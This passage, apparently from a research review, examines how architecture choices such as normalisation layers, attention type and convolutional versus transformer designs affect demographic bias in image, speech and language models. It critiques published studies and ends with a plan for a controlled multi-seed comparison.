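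The theory assumes that the outlier barely affects $\sigma$, so it fits a very small group better than the 10 percent group in the example. The assumption is reasonable for one image in a batch of 256, because an outlier three standard deviations from the mean would contribute only 3.5 percent of that batch's variance, whereas the 10 percent group contributes 46 percent in the example.

Even if BatchNorm makes a network memorise more about a small group, the gap between groups could widen or narrow. Memorising wrong labels would hurt the small group, but memorising correct labels for its unusual members might help it.

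Other experiments complicate the link between BatchNorm and memorisation. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) trained networks on algorithmic tasks with some wrong answers and found that BatchNorm weakened the neurons that memorised those answers. It found no such effect for LayerNorm. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) found that convolutional layers held most of the memorised information in its image models, and BatchNorm layers very little. This is compatible with Doan and colleagues' result, because BatchNorm could change what the convolutional layers memorise without storing it itself.

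### Why ordinary language models avoid this problem

With LayerNorm or RMSNorm, a model computes the same vectors for a sentence about a Muslim woman whatever else is in the batch. Groups still affect each other during training, because every sentence changes the shared weights, but this happens with any kind of normalisation.

LayerNorm can remove information in a different way. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, show that subtracting a vector's mean removes its component along the all-ones direction, $\mathbf{1}=(1,1,\dots,1)$:

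$$\mathbf{x}-\mu\mathbf{1}=\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{1}})\,\hat{\mathbf{1}},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{1}}=\frac{\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt d}$$

RMSNorm skips this step and keeps the component. Suppose a model represented membership of a group by adding 3 to every entry of a token's vector, which would turn (2, 4, 6) into (5, 7, 9). With every scale at 1 and every shift at 0, the two layers would give:

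| Input | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) |
| (5, 7, 9) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (0.70, 0.97, 1.25) |

LayerNorm erases this signal, and its learned scale and shift cannot restore it because they are the same for every token. With RMSNorm, the vectors still differ when they reach later layers.

A real model is unlikely to store a demographic signal this way, since it can use thousands of other directions. A signal in a random direction of a 4,096-dimensional space has, on average, only 0.02 percent of its squared length along the all-ones direction.

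Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven language models to measure how much subtracting the mean would remove from each vector. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, which is zero when the two are at 90 degrees. The average angle before normalisation was between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees in six of the models, including both Llama models, which use RMSNorm and so never subtract the mean. In GPT-2 XL, it was 101.5 degrees, which puts about 4 percent of a vector's squared length along the all-ones direction.

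These averages suggest that replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm would change very little of the demographic information a model keeps. They don't rule out an effect, because a small component could still carry information about a group, and Gupta and colleagues did not look for demographic signals.

No published experiment appears to have compared the bias profiles of language models that differ only in whether they use LayerNorm or RMSNorm, or only in where the normalisation layers are placed.

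### Where the normalisation layer goes

The original transformer normalises each vector after the residual connection, an arrangement called Post-LN. Pre-LN instead normalises the input to each attention or feed-forward step. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that modern transformers have replaced Post-LN with Pre-LN and other arrangements.

Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, studied how the two arrangements affect memorisation. They changed 1 percent of the training labels at random and trained 13 language and image models until each fitted every label. They then repeated the training without LayerNorm's learned scale and shift, but kept the normalisation.

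The Post-LN models, such as BERT, kept nearly the same test accuracy, memorised fewer wrong labels and often predicted the true ones instead. The Pre-LN models, such as GPT-2 and Qwen2, lost test accuracy and still memorised many of the wrong labels. The layers nearest the input had the most influence in both types.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* that the learned scale and shift increase the risk of overfitting, which conflicts with the Pre-LN result. In their experiments, LayerNorm did better on four datasets without the scale and shift.

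The placement of the normalisation layers may not be the reason the two types of model behaved differently. The Post-LN models were all language models related to BERT, while the Pre-LN models included GPT-style models and image transformers. The two groups therefore also differed in attention direction, pretraining and sometimes the kind of data. RoBERTa was included in both arrangements, which allows a much closer comparison.

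Less memorisation would not necessarily mean less bias. When a Post-LN model ignores a wrong label and follows the general pattern, it becomes more accurate. But a male nurse in a corpus where most nurses are women is also an exception to a pattern, and a model that memorises fewer exceptions might call him "she". This experiment used random wrong labels, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Tuning only the normalisation layers

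Tuning LayerNorm's scale and shift parameters can change a trained model's bias. In *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022) tuned only these parameters in GPT-2 small, about 38,000 of its 124 million. They used 3,680 sentences from WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs, which include stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions. The table shows StereoSet scores, where 50 is neutral, with standard deviations over ten tuning runs.

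| Category | Original GPT-2 | Only LayerNorm tuned | All weights tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 62.67 | 60.07 ± 1.29 | 61.47 ± 0.79 |
| Profession | 63.97 | 61.30 ± 0.80 | 62.46 ± 0.95 |
| Race | 60.35 | 61.73 ± 0.52 | 60.87 ± 0.54 |
| Religion | 58.02 | 58.57 ± 1.94 | 57.27 ± 2.27 |
| Overall | 61.93 | 61.24 ± 0.45 | 61.41 ± 0.52 |

The overall score fell by only 0.7 points because the categories moved in different directions. The gender and profession scores fell by about 2.6 points each, and the race score rose by 1.4, a clear increase given the small spread between runs. WinoBias supplied about a third of the sentences and covers only gender and occupations, which may explain the pattern.

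Gira and colleagues suggest that the prejudice StereoSet measures lies in a small part of the model. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because rescaling the vectors in every block changes what all the frozen attention and feed-forward layers compute. The experiment also added new training data, so it doesn't compare models trained on the same data.

### Normalising groups separately

To reduce group gaps, *FairAdaBN* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives each group its own BatchNorm statistics, scale and shift, while the groups share the network's other weights. In the 90-to-10 example, both group means would become 0 before the learned shifts were applied. *FairAdaBN* also adds a loss term that penalises the model for predicting diagnoses at different rates in the two groups.

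The test used 16,577 photographs of skin conditions, about 30 percent of them showing darker skin. The ordinary model was more accurate for darker skin, even though fewer photographs showed it. The table shows the two changes separately. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the two groups in the share of actual cases that the model detects.

| BatchNorm | Extra loss term | Accuracy (%) | Gap |
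|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | No | 87.5 | 10.4 |
| Separate | No | 87.2 | 9.3 |
| Shared | Yes | 85.0 | 15.3 |
| Separate | Yes | 84.7 | 7.7 |

The 15.3 is derived from a published score that combines accuracy and fairness. Separate normalisation alone reduced the gap by about 1 point, and the loss term alone increased it. Together they reduced it by 2.7 points, but chance could explain this improvement because there were only three runs and the combined method had a standard deviation of 3.9. The loss of accuracy is much clearer. On a second skin dataset, with men and women as the groups, the gap fell from 6.1 to 4.9 and accuracy fell from 92.5 to 89.1 percent. The model also needs each patient's group as an input when it makes a diagnosis.

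GroupMixNorm, from Pandey, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *GroupMixNorm Layer for Learning Fair Models*, needs group labels only during training. It normalises each group separately, then gives both groups the same mean and standard deviation, which it mixes from the two original sets:

$$\mu_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\mu_1+(1-\lambda)\mu_2,\qquad \sigma_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\sigma_1+(1-\lambda)\sigma_2$$

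The layer draws $\lambda$ at random for each batch. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 in the example, both groups get a mean of 0.3. Later layers can't use the difference between the group means to make predictions, so they have to learn other features. After training, the layer switches off and the original difference returns, but the later layers have not learned to rely on it.

Pandey and colleagues used US census records to predict who had a high income. The model's average precision, which measures how well it ranks high earners above other people, was 0.77 out of 1. The differences between men and women were below 0.03 on three fairness measures. These differences could be small simply because the model predicted high incomes for very few people. A good average precision doesn't exclude this possibility, because it depends only on the ranking, while the fairness measures depend on the score above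 which the model predicts a high income.

Kose and Shen (2022), in *FairNorm*, normalised each group separately in graph neural networks, which make predictions about a person partly from the people connected to them. They added one penalty that brings the groups' means closer together after normalisation and another that limits how far individuals can be from their group's mean. They tested the method on two samples of a Slovak social network, with region as the group, and on a network of US defendants, with race as the group. The table shows the difference between groups, in percentage points, in how often the model predicts the positive outcome, with standard deviations over five random splits of the data.

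| Network | No normalisation | Separate normalisation | Separate normalisation and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network, first sample | 6.77 ± 1.8 | 5.57 ± 1.3 | 1.35 ± 1.2 |
| Social network, second sample | 1.66 ± 1.6 | 2.48 ± 1.2 | 1.26 ± 1.2 |
| Defendants | 8.89 ± 0.7 | 8.87 ± 1.2 | 8.45 ± 1.0 |

Kose and Shen also used a second fairness measure and a second version of the network, giving 12 comparisons. Separate normalisation alone reduced the gap in six and increased it in the other six. Adding the penalties brought the gap below that of the unnormalised network in all 12, with similar accuracy, although many reductions were smaller than the spread between data splits.

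The penalties therefore seem to matter more than the normalisation. On the first social network sample, where the improvement was largest, a penalty on the model's predictions instead of its normalised vectors reduced the gap to 2.12 ± 2.0. That is too close to FairNorm's 1.35 ± 1.2 to show that either penalty works better.

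## Image and speech models trained on the same data

Image and speech researchers often train several networks on one dataset and compare each network's results across demographic groups. These studies show that changing the network can change the gap between groups, sometimes substantially. They do not show that transformers are consistently more or less biased than other designs, and most of the studies changed the training settings along with the architecture.

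Many of these comparisons are between convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, treats each patch like a token, and lets every patch attend to every other patch from the first layer.

### Face recognition with 29 networks

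Sukthanker, Dooley and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Architectures and Hyper-parameters for Fairness in Face Recognition*, ran the largest of these experiments. They trained 29 architectures on a gender-balanced subset of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They trained each architecture 9 to 13 times, for 355 runs in total. The runs differed in the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate (the size of the updates) and the head (a final layer with its own loss function).

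A face-recognition network turns each photograph into a vector, and photographs of the same person should have similar vectors. The error is the share of photographs whose closest match shows someone else. A photograph's rank is the number of photographs of other people that lie closer to it than a photograph of the same person does, so a correct match has a rank of 0. The main group gap in the study is

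$$\text{rank disparity}=\left|\operatorname{mean}_{x\in\text{men}}\mathrm{Rank}(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\in\text{women}}\mathrm{Rank}(x)\right|$$

Among runs with an error below 0.3, error correlated only weakly with rank disparity (−0.11). Sukthanker and colleagues therefore looked for Pareto-optimal runs, which no other run beat on both error and disparity. These included versions of two convolutional networks, the Dual Path Network (DPN) and ReXNet, and of TNT, a vision transformer.

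Other fairness measures gave a different list. One alternative divides the men's average rank by the women's and takes the distance of the result from 1. Two invented networks show how the measures can disagree:

| | Men's average rank | Women's average rank | Rank disparity | Distance of ratio from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Network B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

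Network B makes far fewer errors on both women and men, which shrinks the difference between their error rates. But its errors fall more heavily on women, so the ratio of women's error rate to men's is worse.

Neither the number of parameters nor the number of BatchNorm layers predicted fairness across the 29 architectures. *The Larger The Fairer?* (2022), however, found that larger networks within the same series generally had more even accuracy across groups. Both results could be right, because differences between series may hide a trend within each one.

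The experiment does not separate the effect of architecture from that of the training settings. Sukthanker and colleagues did not report how much of the variation in disparity was between architectures rather than between runs of the same architecture. They also ran each combination of architecture and settings only once, so differences between runs of the same architecture partly reflect the training seed. The best settings depended on the network. Xception65 did best with a head called ArcFace, while Inception-ResNet did best with two other heads. Training every network with the same settings would not have solved the problem, because those settings would have suited some networks better than others.

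### Searching for a fairer network

Sukthanker and colleagues then used an architecture search, in which an algorithm picks a network, trains it and uses the result to pick the next one. They started from DPN, whose repeating block contains three convolutions. For each convolution, the algorithm could choose a filter 1, 3 or 5 pixels wide and put BatchNorm before the convolution, after it or nowhere. That gives nine options for each convolution and 729 possible blocks. The algorithm also chose the head, optimiser and learning rate.

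To save computing power, the search trained candidates for 25 epochs (passes through the data) and continued only the more promising ones, up to 100 epochs. It combined the rescaled error $e$ and disparity $r$ into a single score to minimise:

$$\max\{we,\,(1-w)r\}+0.05\,[we+(1-w)r]$$

The weight $w$ changes at random between 0 and 1 during the search, so the search explores different trade-offs. Taking the maximum stops a very low error from cancelling out a very high disparity.

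On CelebA, the networks from the search had errors of 0.03 to 0.04, while the most accurate existing network had an error of 0.05. No existing network with an error below 0.1 matched the networks from the search on both measures. The researchers trained each finalist with four seeds for this comparison. Results for two existing networks, VoVNet and DenseNet, varied widely between seeds, which is a reason to distrust small differences among the original 355 runs.

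A later version of the study repeated the search on VGGFace2, another set of face photographs. The last column below shows how far the ratio of men's errors to women's errors was from 1.

| Network | Error (%) | Rank disparity | Distance of error ratio from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC_301, from the search | 3.66 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| DPN | 3.98 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| ReXNet | 4.09 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 5.47 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

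SMAC_301 had a rank disparity about 40 percent lower than Swin's, but the relative difference between men's and women's errors was almost the same for both networks. Much of the gain may therefore have come from fewer errors for both men and women. SMAC_301's lead over DPN is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives DPN's error as 3.56 percent, which would make DPN more accurate.

*Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, a summary of the project, argues that architecture and training settings matter much more than the usual methods for reducing bias, but the project's results are less clear-cut. One of these methods lowered Swin's rank disparity from 0.38 to 0.25, close to SMAC_301's level, and slightly reduced its error, but raised DPN's disparity from 0.27 to 0.36.

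The researchers tested the trained networks, without retraining them, on AgeDB, a dataset of faces of different ages. The results give a rough idea of how much the training settings contributed. The age gap is the largest difference between any two of four age groups.

| Training data | Network | Accuracy (%) | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | DPN, trained with SGD | 71.9 | 22.5 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN, trained with AdamW | 61.3 | 21.1 |
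| VGGFace2 | SMAC_301 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| CelebA | DPN, CosFace head | 65.6 | 27.2 |
| CelebA | DPN, MagFace head | 68.2 | 31.3 |
| CelebA | SMAC_000 | 80.2 | 19.6 |
| CelebA | SMAC_010 | 80.4 | 26.5 |
| CelebA | SMAC_680 | 79.9 | 20.1 |

Changing DPN's settings moved its accuracy by up to 10.6 points and its age gap by up to 4.1. Replacing DPN with a network from the search changed the results by similar or larger amounts. But the search also tuned the learning rate over a continuous range, while the existing networks were trained with only a few fixed values, so some of the new networks' advantage could come from better tuning. A search over DPN's settings alone, with its architecture fixed, would have shown how much of the advantage came from tuning.

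SMAC_000 and SMAC_010 have almost equal accuracy, but their age gaps differ by 6.9 points. If the digits in their names refer to the numbered options in the search, the two blocks differ only in whether BatchNorm comes before or after the middle convolution. The difference in age gaps would then fit the idea that BatchNorm affects groups unequally by normalising them together. This evidence is weak because the networks may also have had different learning rates.

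Other searches also varied more than the architecture. *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS* (2023) searched for networks that make predictions from tables of data. Searching for accuracy and fairness together produced much fairer networks than searching for accuracy alone, with no loss of accuracy, but the search also covered the training settings. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) also included the mix of groups in each training batch in its search.

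The blocks from the face-recognition search are of little use for language models, which don't normally use BatchNorm or two-dimensional filters. The finding that accuracy and group gaps are only weakly related is more relevant, because it means the language model design with the lowest loss may not have the smallest gaps.

### Heart scans with different mixes of patients

*An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2023) varied the training mix to test whether some networks are more sensitive than others to a missing group. The networks outline the chambers and muscle of the heart in magnetic resonance scans. Three were convolutional (U-Net, nnU-Net and DeepLabv3+) and one, Swin-Unet, was a transformer.

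Each training set had 176 people. In one experiment the share of women was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, with equal numbers of Black and White people. In the other, the share of Black people varied in the same way, with equal numbers of men and women. The researchers matched the groups by age and tested every network on 84 people, half from each group. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient,

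$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where $A$ is the area an expert marked and $B$ is the area the network marked. A perfect outline scores 1. The next two tables show gaps between the groups' median scores, multiplied by 100. A negative number in the first means that the network did worse for women.

| Women in training set | nnU-Net | U-Net | DeepLabv3+ | Swin-Unet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
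| 0% | −0.4 | −4.2 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| 25% | 0.3 | −2.4 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| 50% | 0.3 | −4.1 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| 75% | 0.0 | −2.5 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| 100% | 0.2 | −3.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

A positive number in the second table means that the network did worse for Black people.

| Black people in training set | nnU-Net | U-Net | DeepLabv3+ | Swin-Unet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 18 |
| 25% | −1.8 | 2.2 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
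| 50% | −3.3 | −1.9 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| 75% | −4.3 | 0.8 | −1.1 | −3.6 |
| 100% | −7.4 | −0.8 | −2.7 | −4.8 |

Lee and colleagues found a significant racial gap in all four networks for at least some training mixes, and a significant sex gap in every network except nnU-Net. The transformer had by far the largest racial gap when the training set contained no Black people, but a mix with 25 percent Black people removed that gap. With a balanced training set, its racial gap was smaller than nnU-Net's. U-Net had the largest sex gap and nnU-Net had almost none, although both are convolutional networks and nnU-Net is based on U-Net.

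Heart size may partly explain the sex gap. Men in the sample were on average 13 centimetres taller and 13 kilograms heavier than women. If a network draws the edge of a circular chamber one pixel too far in, the Dice score is about 0.90 for a radius of 10 pixels and 0.87 for a radius of 8. With an error of half a pixel, the scores are 0.95 and 0.94. The same error therefore lowers the Dice score more in a small heart, and the difference shrinks as the network becomes more accurate. This fits the results for the balanced training set, where the more accurate networks had smaller sex gaps. nnU-Net had the highest overall score (0.926), followed by DeepLabv3+ (0.918), Swin-Unet (0.892) and U-Net (0.858). Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

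The networks also had different loss functions, learning rates and lengths of training, and only Swin-Unet started from pretrained weights. nnU-Net combines the outputs of several trained models, which could reduce its errors regardless of architecture. The study does not report repeating the training with different random seeds, though the results for U-Net suggest that this was needed. U-Net's overall score rose from 0.865 to 0.903 and then fell to 0.854 as the share of Black people in the training data rose from 50 to 75 to 100 percent, although the number of training scans did not change.

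The heart-scan networks differed most when one group was missing from the training data, which is the most useful clue for language models. Average loss also constrains a model least on rare contexts, so language model designs may differ most on groups that the corpus barely mentions. However, one run per network is too little to establish this pattern even for heart scans.

### Do vision transformers show more gender bias?

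*Biased Attention* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2023) concluded that vision transformers amplify gender bias more than convolutional networks do. The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained networks of each kind to recognise four occupations: chief executive, engineer, nurse and school teacher. They used two training sets of 3,600 images each. One had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. In the other, 90 percent of the executives and engineers were men and 90 percent of the nurses and teachers were women.

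Their main measure is the difference in accuracy between the two versions of a network on a balanced test set. If a network ignores gender, the skewed training set should do little harm and the difference should be small. They repeated the training five times for each network and dataset, making 80 models, but reported only the averages:

| Convolutional network | Accuracy difference | Vision transformer | Accuracy difference |
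|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.06 | ViT-L/16 | 0.13 |
| Inception | 0.10 | ViT-B/16 | 0.17 |
| VGG16 | 0.10 | ViT-B/32 | 0.18 |
| ResNet152 | 0.18 | ViT-L/32 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.11 | Average | 0.17 |

The average difference is 54 percent larger for the transformers than for the convolutional networks, but one convolutional network, ResNet152, had a larger difference than two of the transformers. A $t$-test that treats each network as one observation gives a $p$-value of about 0.1, so four networks of each kind are too few to support a claim about convolutional networks and vision transformers in general.

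The transformers also seem to have learned the task badly. Mandal and colleagues give each difference as a percentage of the network's accuracy after balanced training, so that accuracy can be calculated. It was roughly 54 to 74 percent for the convolutional networks and only 42 to 48 percent for the transformers. If the skewed training set lowered accuracy, the transformers' accuracy fell to between 26 and 29 percent. Guessing among four occupations would give 25 percent, and so would a network that could recognise only gender. The result might therefore reflect strong gender bias, poor training or both.

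The researchers also fine-tuned the models differently. They updated every layer of the transformers but only the last two blocks of the convolutional networks, so training on the skewed images could change more of each transformer.

A second measure tested whether the networks' image vectors for an occupation were closer to those for men or for women. The transformers had stronger associations in three of four tests. The exception was the test with hidden faces and balanced training data, where the convolutional networks' total was 0.79 and the transformers' was 0.44. The convolutional networks' total after skewed training was 0.60, and learned bias doesn't easily explain why it would be higher after balanced training. Each occupation had only five test images of men and five of women, so the measure may be very noisy.

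CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, comes in versions with either a transformer or a convolutional image network. Mandal and colleagues used four versions to predict people's occupations from 100 options. For images of women, the three most frequent predictions made up about 59 percent of the total from the transformer versions and 53 percent from the convolutional ones. For images of men, the shares were about 48 and 47 percent.

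Tests of facial expression recognition gave a similar ordering. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) compared seven models and found the least overall bias in two convolutional networks, ResNet and XceptionNet, and the most in ViT and CLIP, even though ViT and CLIP were often at least as accurate. But CLIP also differs from ordinary image classifiers in its pretraining data and objective, so its result can't be attributed to the transformer design.

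### A transformer with smaller ethnic gaps

Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026), in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, reached a more favourable conclusion about transformers. They trained networks to distinguish a real face from a printed photograph, a replayed video or a mask, using African and East Asian faces, and kept Central Asian faces for testing. The table shows the average of the percentage of attacks accepted and the percentage of genuine faces rejected, except in the last column, which gives only the percentage of genuine Central Asian faces rejected.

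| Network | African error | East Asian error | Gap | Central Asian faces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, pretrained | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 10.44 |
| DeiT-S, pretrained transformer | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 2.89 |
| ViT-Tiny, transformer trained from scratch | 1.35 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 2.04 |

The transformer trained from scratch made 3.3 times as many errors on African faces as on East Asian faces. The pretrained transformer had a much smaller gap, which the researchers describe as an 83 percent reduction. The baseline for that figure is an older method based on hand-designed texture features, not ResNet18, and the calculation compares a gap in error rates with a gap in accuracy. The pretrained transformer had no advantage over ResNet18 on the two groups in the training data.

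DeiT-S's advantage was on Central Asian faces, where ResNet18 rejected about one genuine face in ten. Much of this problem came from ResNet18's cut-off for deciding whether a face was real. ResNet18 accepted no attacks at that cut-off, so a less strict one could have reduced the rejections. At the cut-off where rejecting genuine faces and accepting attacks are equally common, ResNet18 had an error rate of 1.90 percent and DeiT-S had 0.86 percent. DeiT-S was still better, but by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.6.

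Pretraining does not explain the result for Central Asian faces, because the transformer trained from scratch rejected even fewer of them. Both transformers did better than the convolutional network, which is some evidence that architecture has an effect. However, Ntung and colleagues found that restarting ViT-Tiny's training could lower its accuracy from 96.5 to 92 percent. They mention repeated runs but don't report how much any of the gaps varied between them, so the 3.3-fold disparity could be partly due to the random seed. ViT-Tiny was also much smaller than DeiT-S, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

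### Why the results conflict

The amount of pretraining can reverse which of the two families performs better. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A network can classify most images correctly by relying on the background, but it then misclassifies a waterbird over land. The researchers therefore measured each network's accuracy on the one combination of bird and background, out of four, where it was least accurate.

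| Pretraining images | Vision transformers: three sizes | Average | Convolutional networks: three sizes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 71.7, 85.5, 89.3 | 82.2 | 75.1, 77.5, 80.5 | 77.7 |
| 1.3 million | 41.8, 46.7, 44.6 | 44.4 | 63.5, 64.9, 60.3 | 62.9 |

With more pretraining, the transformers were on average 4.5 points better than the convolutional networks, although the smallest transformer did worse than every convolutional network. With less pretraining, the transformers were 18.5 points worse. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that convolution builds in useful assumptions about images, such as the importance of neighbouring pixels, while a transformer must learn these from data. A transformer that has not learned enough may rely on the background instead. The two sets of transformers also used different data augmentation (random changes to the training images), which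 could explain part of the reversal.

The researchers also tested a demographic shortcut by training networks to recognise grey hair in CelebA, where about 80 percent of the people with grey hair were men. After the larger pretraining, the transformers scored 88.6 to 94.1 percent on their hardest group, compared with 87.7 to 89.8 percent for the convolutional networks, with each result averaged over three runs. The largest transformer's lead of 4.3 points was well above the spread between its runs, but the smallest transformer's lead of 0.9 points was not.

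Pretraining could therefore explain why Mandal and colleagues found more bias in transformers. Their networks may have had too little pretraining to learn the task from 3,600 images without using gender. But pretraining cannot explain every result, because DeiT-S, which had less pretraining, did badly on Waterbirds, while a network of the same design had a small ethnic gap in the face-spoofing study.

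The task probably matters as well. In the skewed occupation images, a person's gender predicts the right answer, so a network can use it as a shortcut. In the spoofing data, each person contributed one genuine recording and three attacks, whatever their ethnicity, so ethnicity doesn't help a network determine whether a face is real. An architecture that makes broad visual cues easier to learn could increase bias in the first task and still help with unfamiliar faces in the second.

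Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023) found in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* that vision transformers trained on the same images could have opposite biases if their self-supervised objectives differed. These objectives create a training task from unlabelled images. Training models to tell images apart led to less bias than training them to generate images.

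If the better design can change with the amount of pretraining data, small language models trained on tens of millions of words, like those of Kabir and colleagues, may not predict the effect of the same design choice in models trained on trillions of words. The shortcut explanation also applies to text, as when a classifier treats the word "women" as a sign of abuse. Two architectures with similar group gaps on a dataset without such a shortcut could have different gaps on a dataset that contains one.

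### Wide and narrow speech models

The speech comparison is closer to language modelling, because its networks are transformers that learned from unlabelled data. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares shallow, wide versions of Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and MelHuBERT with deep, narrow ones. The wide versions had 3 layers and vectors of 640 numbers, the narrow ones had 12 layers and vectors of 384, and both had eight attention heads per layer. Each model's two versions had 16 to 21 million parameters, differed by less than a million, and trained on the same 960 hours of English audiobooks.

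The researchers used a speech version of SEAT, the association score that Yang and colleagues applied to BERT. It measures whether a model associates one group's voices more closely with positive emotion than another group's. They treated a score of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Positive scores indicate bias in favour of young over old speakers, Americans over Koreans, and women over men.

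| Model | Age: wide, narrow | Nationality: wide, narrow | Gender: wide, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.40, 0.49 | 0.31, 0.52 | 0.07, 0.85 |
| HuBERT | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.33, 0.62 | 0.54, 0.91 |
| MelHuBERT | 0.14, 0.44 | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.92, 1.33 |

The wide version had less bias in eight of the nine comparisons. The difference was largest for gender, where the average fell from 1.03 to 0.51. Making a model larger had no consistent effect. The large Wav2Vec2 model was more biased about nationality than the medium-sized one, but less biased about gender.

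The consistency is suggestive, but the study reports no repeated runs with different seeds, and all nine comparisons used the same set of at most a few hundred recordings. With about 60 recordings per group, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.19, so several of the smaller differences could be noise. The gender difference for Wav2Vec2 is much too large to be explained by this standard error, although a different seed might still change it.

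The wide models may also have learned less about speech. Lin and colleagues found that bias tended to grow during training, as it did in the language model OLMo 2 1B. If 3 layers learn more slowly than 12, the wide model could have less bias after the same number of steps because it is at an earlier stage of learning. The researchers tested how well their compressed models recognised speech sounds, but did not report this test for the wide and narrow models. Without those results, we can't separate the effect of a model's shape from the effect of its ability.

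In their compression experiments, removing rows from the feed-forward layers of trained models generally reduced bias, while removing attention heads consistently reduced only age bias. This agrees with the results of editing feed-forward neurons in Llama and Gemma.

The comparison of wide and narrow models would be the easiest of these image and speech experiments to repeat with text. Kabir and colleagues found no significant effect of depth in their small language models, but they kept the width fixed, so their deeper models also had more parameters. Training some language models with 3 wide layers and others with 12 narrow ones would keep the number of parameters nearly constant. Comparing them when they predict ordinary text equally well would also show whether shape affects bias or only how fast the models learn.

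## How to run a controlled comparison

To learn whether architecture changes demographic bias, researchers would need to train each design several times on the same text, with a different random seed each time, and compare the average bias scores. None of the language-model bias studies described so far did this for every design. Detecting a one-point difference in the overall CrowS-Pairs score would take about 48 small models and several thousand dollars of computing.

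The plan below crosses two attention types with two normalisation layers, which gives four designs:

| | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 12 runs | 12 runs |
| Sparsemax attention | 12 runs | 12 runs |

Every run trains a causal transformer of the same shape as Pythia 410M, with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, on about 20 billion tokens. Pythia models were trained on far more text, but van der Wal and colleagues found that their scores for linguistic knowledge were already close to final after about 20 billion tokens. Pythia 1B's CrowS-Pairs score was 0.527 after a similar amount of text and 0.559 at the end of training.

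Crossing the two changes takes fewer runs than testing each one separately, because the same 48 models can be split into 24 softmax and 24 sparsemax models for one comparison and 24 LayerNorm and 24 RMSNorm models for the other. A sliding window or another form of attention could replace sparsemax without changing the rest of the plan.

### What to hold fixed

Researchers should train all four designs on the same documents in the same order, with the same tokeniser and training objective. Setting the same seed in the software may not guarantee this. Training software usually packs documents into sequences of a fixed length, and Pythia's software shuffles the documents before packing them. Each of van der Wal and colleagues' seeds therefore produced different sequences as well as a different order. For each seed, researchers should build the packed dataset once and use it for all four designs.

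The depth, width, number of heads, position of the normalisation layers, batch size, numerical precision and hardware should also stay the same. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama-style transformer with 19 modified versions. Retraining the unmodified model on a different kind of chip changed its average accuracy on 12 tasks by only 0.01 points, but changed its accuracy on individual tasks by up to 2.5 points. A model's bias profile could shift in the same way while the average barely changes.

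The four designs can even share their starting weights. Sparsemax has no weights of its own, and LayerNorm's extra shift normally starts at zero. Each seed then gives a matched set of four runs, which can make the comparison more precise. For two designs $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

so the difference between them varies less if their scores rise and fall together from seed to seed. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* gives an example with reaction times. Each condition has a variance of 9,000 and the covariance is 7,200, so the difference has a variance of 3,600 instead of 18,000. If bias scores were correlated as strongly, the experiment would need about a fifth as many runs.

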